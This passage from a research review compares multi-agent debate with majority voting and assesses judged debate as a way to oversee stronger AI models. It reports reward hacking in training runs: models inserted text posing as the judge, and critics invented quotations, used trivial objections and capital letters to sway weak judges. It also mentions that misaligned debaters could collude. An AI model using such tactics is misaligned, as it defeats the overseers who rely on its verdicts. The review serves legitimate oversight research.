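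Over five runs, choosing complementary copies improved debate by an average of about one to two points. Hu and colleagues tried a simpler method. After each round, they passed on only the five most varied of seven responses, but they found no consistent improvement.

### Checking the proposals

A right answer from a minority is useful only if the other agents can recognise that it is right. Zhao and colleagues found that debate gave Qwen2.5-3B little gain over its opening vote, while the newer Qwen3-4B improved on its opening vote and stayed ahead of it. They suggest that some models can check the answers they read, while others mostly mix them. This explanation is plausible, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the first averages four tests and the second only two.

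They also compared Qwen3-4B debates with a majority vote over 20 answers. After three exchanges, four agents averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for voting. Most of that lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of 0.8 points. With OLMo3-7B, debate led by 1.9 points overall but trailed on both maths tests. On one of these tests, all four teams that Zhao and colleagues studied scored lower after debate than a vote on their opening answers, although each team had correct minority answers that debate could have recovered.

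An outside check, such as running a program to see whether it works, could help more. In the example with a threshold of 75%, a checker that allowed every correction and blocked 90% of new mistakes would raise the threshold to about 97%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate with such a check on 80 Python problems where each agent had only part of the information. Debate with the check scored 8.7 points higher than a control with irrelevant messages, but the uncertainty range was −1.3 to 18.8. A fair comparison with voting would give the voters the same checker.

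### Revising alone

Some of debate's gain might come from agents answering again, whatever the others say. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by applying their final decision step to the opening answers, which raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%, compared with 78.5% after three exchanges. But that step adds little to a vote beyond breaking ties, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the agents would have been if each had revised its answer without seeing the others'.

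Bertalanič and Fortuna ran that control with copies of one model, and revising alone did better than unguided debate. The counting theory gives one possible reason. An agent that rereads only its own answer is just as accurate on average, and its answer stays independent of the others, so the vote loses no accuracy.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used another control, replacing each message in a debate with one about a different question. On MMLU-Pro, this version scored 1.7 points lower than ordinary debate and used almost the same number of tokens, so the relevant messages helped little, if at all.

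### Arguing against each other

A debate's instructions can also make agents less accurate. Hu and colleagues compared their cooperative debate with Multi-Persona, a format from Liang and colleagues in which agents oppose each other. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Multi-Persona scored below majority voting on all five datasets and below a single answer on four. On LLMBar, it scored 73.9%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer and 81.8% for cooperative debate.

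Hu and colleagues suggest that the opposing format gives a wrong argument as much chance to persuade as a right one. A debater whose job is to disagree also has to attack correct answers. This fits the earlier finding by Smit and colleagues that accuracy on medical questions improved when debaters were told to agree more often. But the two formats also differ in the number of agents and in how they reach a decision, so the instruction to disagree may not explain the whole gap.

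### Splitting the evidence between agents

When all agents receive the same prompt and have no outside source of information, their messages can't add any information about the answer to what the prompt already contains. Discussion can still help them reason about the prompt, but so can more samples or longer thinking. Discussion can add more when each agent knows something different. Suppose three agents each see one of three coin flips and must say whether the number of heads is odd. They can only guess until they combine all three flips, because knowing one or two gives no clue to the answer.

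Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether Llama3.1-8B could combine evidence in this way. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. These are the results on 200 questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote over five agents, each with partial evidence | 7.7% |
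| Vote over 30 answers, each from partial evidence | 1.0% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| One answer from all the evidence | 92.5% |

Debate beat both votes, including the 30-answer vote, which used nearly as many tokens, but that isn't good evidence that the agents combined what they knew. Voting does badly here because the information each agent sees tends to favor the wrong candidate, so a larger vote picks that candidate even more reliably. Debate also scored below random choice and below the version with irrelevant messages, although that version used 48% more tokens.

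The agents needed to share their private criteria, but all of them did so fully on only 6% of questions. In a further analysis of the debates, 79% of first-round answers named the wrong candidate, and relevant messages mostly kept the agents on that answer. When all five agents had chosen it, an agent changed its answer only 4.4% of the time in ordinary debate, compared with 63% of the time when the messages were irrelevant.

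In a smaller test on 50 questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B got none right in debate with split evidence and all of them right with the full evidence. In its output, 94% of the text was private thinking that the other agents couldn't read. The tests covered only two fairly small models on an artificial task, and stronger agents may share evidence better. But where one model can receive all the evidence, debate uses far more tokens to combine it. Llama used 777 tokens per question to reach its 92.5%, compared with 23,604 in its debates.

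## What this means for debate as oversight of stronger AI

Multi-agent debate's poor record against voting doesn't refute judged debate, in which models argue before a weaker judge. It is meant to help the judge reach a better verdict or to give a model in training a more accurate reward. A vote can't do either if the models share a mistake or have a reason to mislead. Recent tests suggest that a critic can make a weak judge more accurate, and that training with one can reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task better. But critics can also learn to fool the judge.

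### Why honesty might win

Irving and colleagues claim that lies are easier to refute than to defend. If they are right, a debater trained only to win should learn that honesty usually works better than lying.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a judge could settle a question that is too large to check directly. Suppose one model must state how many primes there are below a million and how many fall in each half of that range. If the total is false, at least one of the two smaller counts must be false, and the opponent points to it. The first model then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

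Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. They present the result as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and many arguments don't divide neatly into parts.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on such training. Judges must usually reward right answers. Debaters must not be able to win with false arguments whose flaws are too hard for either side to find. They must also not hold back good arguments during training to stop the training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case on all of these points.

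### Why a vote cannot replace the judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cite the finding that multi-agent debate does no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers. They explain that they are studying a different question, which is whether a weak judge can reach accurate verdicts about stronger models. In many such experiments, researchers tell two debaters to defend opposite answers, so a vote between the debaters would always be a tie.

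A developer could let several strong models answer freely and take a vote. If the models are honest, this may well be more accurate than asking a weaker judge. But the vote would not protect against a shared mistake, or against models that have all learned to give the same misleading answer.

Judged debate doesn't fully avoid this problem. A critic built from the same model as its opponent may overlook the same mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also warns that two misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

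Multi-agent debate also needs extra computation for every answer, because the agents discuss each question. Irving and colleagues designed judged debate mainly for training, after which a model can answer without debating.

Some lessons from the voting tests still apply. A longer discussion isn't evidence of a more accurate verdict, because wrong arguments can persuade a judge just as they can persuade an agent. A fair test should also compare debate with another use of the same resources, such as asking the judge several times.

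### Early tests with hidden text

Debate's clearest early success came when the debaters could read something that the judge couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only their arguments and any quotations, which a tool checked against the text. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The table gives the judges' accuracy in per cent.

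| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Model judges that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much, but not all, of the missing information. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. This is good evidence that the truth was easier to defend in this setting, though the checked quotations probably helped.

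Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks later in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the judge couldn't see a relevant text, but results were mixed on tasks such as maths and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. This fits the earlier point that discussion can add more when the participants know different things. Adding turns made little difference.

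Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were as easily convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. This matters for training because a judge that approves a model's mistakes would reinforce them.

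### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found larger gains on tasks where the judge could see everything. It tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, on programming problems and on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed. Both then argued their positions, and the judge labelled the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This was a fairer comparison than in 2024, since no model had to defend an answer it disagreed with.

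The scores are macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's uses of that label that were correct and R is the share of solutions deserving the label that received it. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

For a sample that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the last two columns show how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem for itself.

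| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
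| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, consultancy improved and the first gain fell to 7.3 points. The last two results are so small that they could be due to chance.

Debate helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those pairings also checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a further test supports the explanation. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B, consultancy rose from 69.2% to 80.5% while debate hardly changed, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

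In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdict directly and done about as well. Oversight is harder when the critic may be trying to mislead, but these critics were free to agree with the proposer and were not trained to win.

A single critique produced nearly all of the gain. For the stronger Qwen pairing, debate scored 83.3% with rebuttals and 84.6% without them. In multi-agent debate, too, most of any improvement came from the first exchange.

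Elasky and colleagues also tested whether the gain came just from using more computation. On the two Qwen pairings, they added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution, and the judge labelled both solutions. The judge's score rose from 69.5% to 71.7% on the stronger pairing, which could be chance, and fell from 69.4% to 63.8% on the weaker one. So adding more one-sided argument did not substitute for a critic. A test closer to majority voting would have the unaided judge give several verdicts on one solution, using the same total computation as the debate, and take the most common verdict.

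### Training against a judge

Better verdicts don't guarantee better training, because a model in training can learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. Its rewards came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. In the debate version, the model being trained also learned to act as a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. A third version used the true answers instead of the judge, to estimate roughly the best result training could reach.

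On problems held out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a fallible judge instead of the true answers.

Without a critic, the model's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. The model learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so avoiding this decline probably matters more than the extra two points.

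Debate training was slower and more expensive, but that doesn't explain its advantage after the peak, because training the version without a critic for longer would have made that version worse.

Both versions averaged eight independent verdicts from the judge for each attempt, but this did not stop reward hacking in the version without a critic, probably because averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose a wrong solution fools the judge 90% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.9 whether the judge gives one verdict or eight. Averaging eight verdicts only reduces the reward's standard deviation from 0.30 to about 0.11, so the model receives an undeserved reward more consistently.

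Debate brought its own form of hacking. In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote at great length and won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but critics still used capital letters and trivial objections to sway the judge. A short limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

An extra turn did help when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its replies short. Critics then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy close to the level with the normal judge. How much a rebuttal helps may therefore depend on how easily the critic can mislead the judge.

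Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie, because after training they use only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Accepting a critic that may lie is reasonable if the proposer becomes more accurate, but it gives no reason to trust what the critic says.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a smaller Qwen model and easier maths problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. The set-ups also differed because Wells and colleagues limited the length of the model's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues think they did this because the model could already solve most of the problems before training. Both studies found that training against a weak judge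 can improve answers, but their results differ on whether debate protects the judge from being exploited.

### People as judges

To judge debates, people have to be able to tell which side is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in a separate group that used consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

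The gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started unusually low. Guessing would give 50%, and the other groups in the study started at 50% to 52%. The reported percentages also imply that the debate group had about 90 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. A larger group improved from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, before discussing them. That rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real benefit more plausible.

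Results for model judges were mixed. When the prompt supplied no beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. The small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is unlikely to be chance.

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. When they weighted people's votes by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Most of this gain came from the debate, since individuals in the same data scored 61.3% after reading a debate and an unweighted vote scored 62.5%.

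With panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges, weighted voting rose only from 52.5% to 55.3%, which could be chance, and panels of seven did no better. But Carro and colleagues prompted the judges with true or false beliefs and gave half the panels a majority with false beliefs, so an ordinary vote was bound to start near 50%. The result therefore doesn't show that voting among model judges is useless.

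Judges who discuss their verdicts are in effect holding a multi-agent debate, with similar results. Discussion didn't help people, but it raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance. Judges in the minority on these same-model panels gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

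Persuasive tricks can also move human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tricks: jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or early information meant to anchor the reader's opinion. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2), but no single trick had a statistically significant effect.

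Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so the same tricks might have less effect in ordinary debates. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways the judge. Recognising a trick may offer some protection, but only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

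People were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. That difference is hard to interpret because the study used just four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each one, so some stories may have been harder than others.
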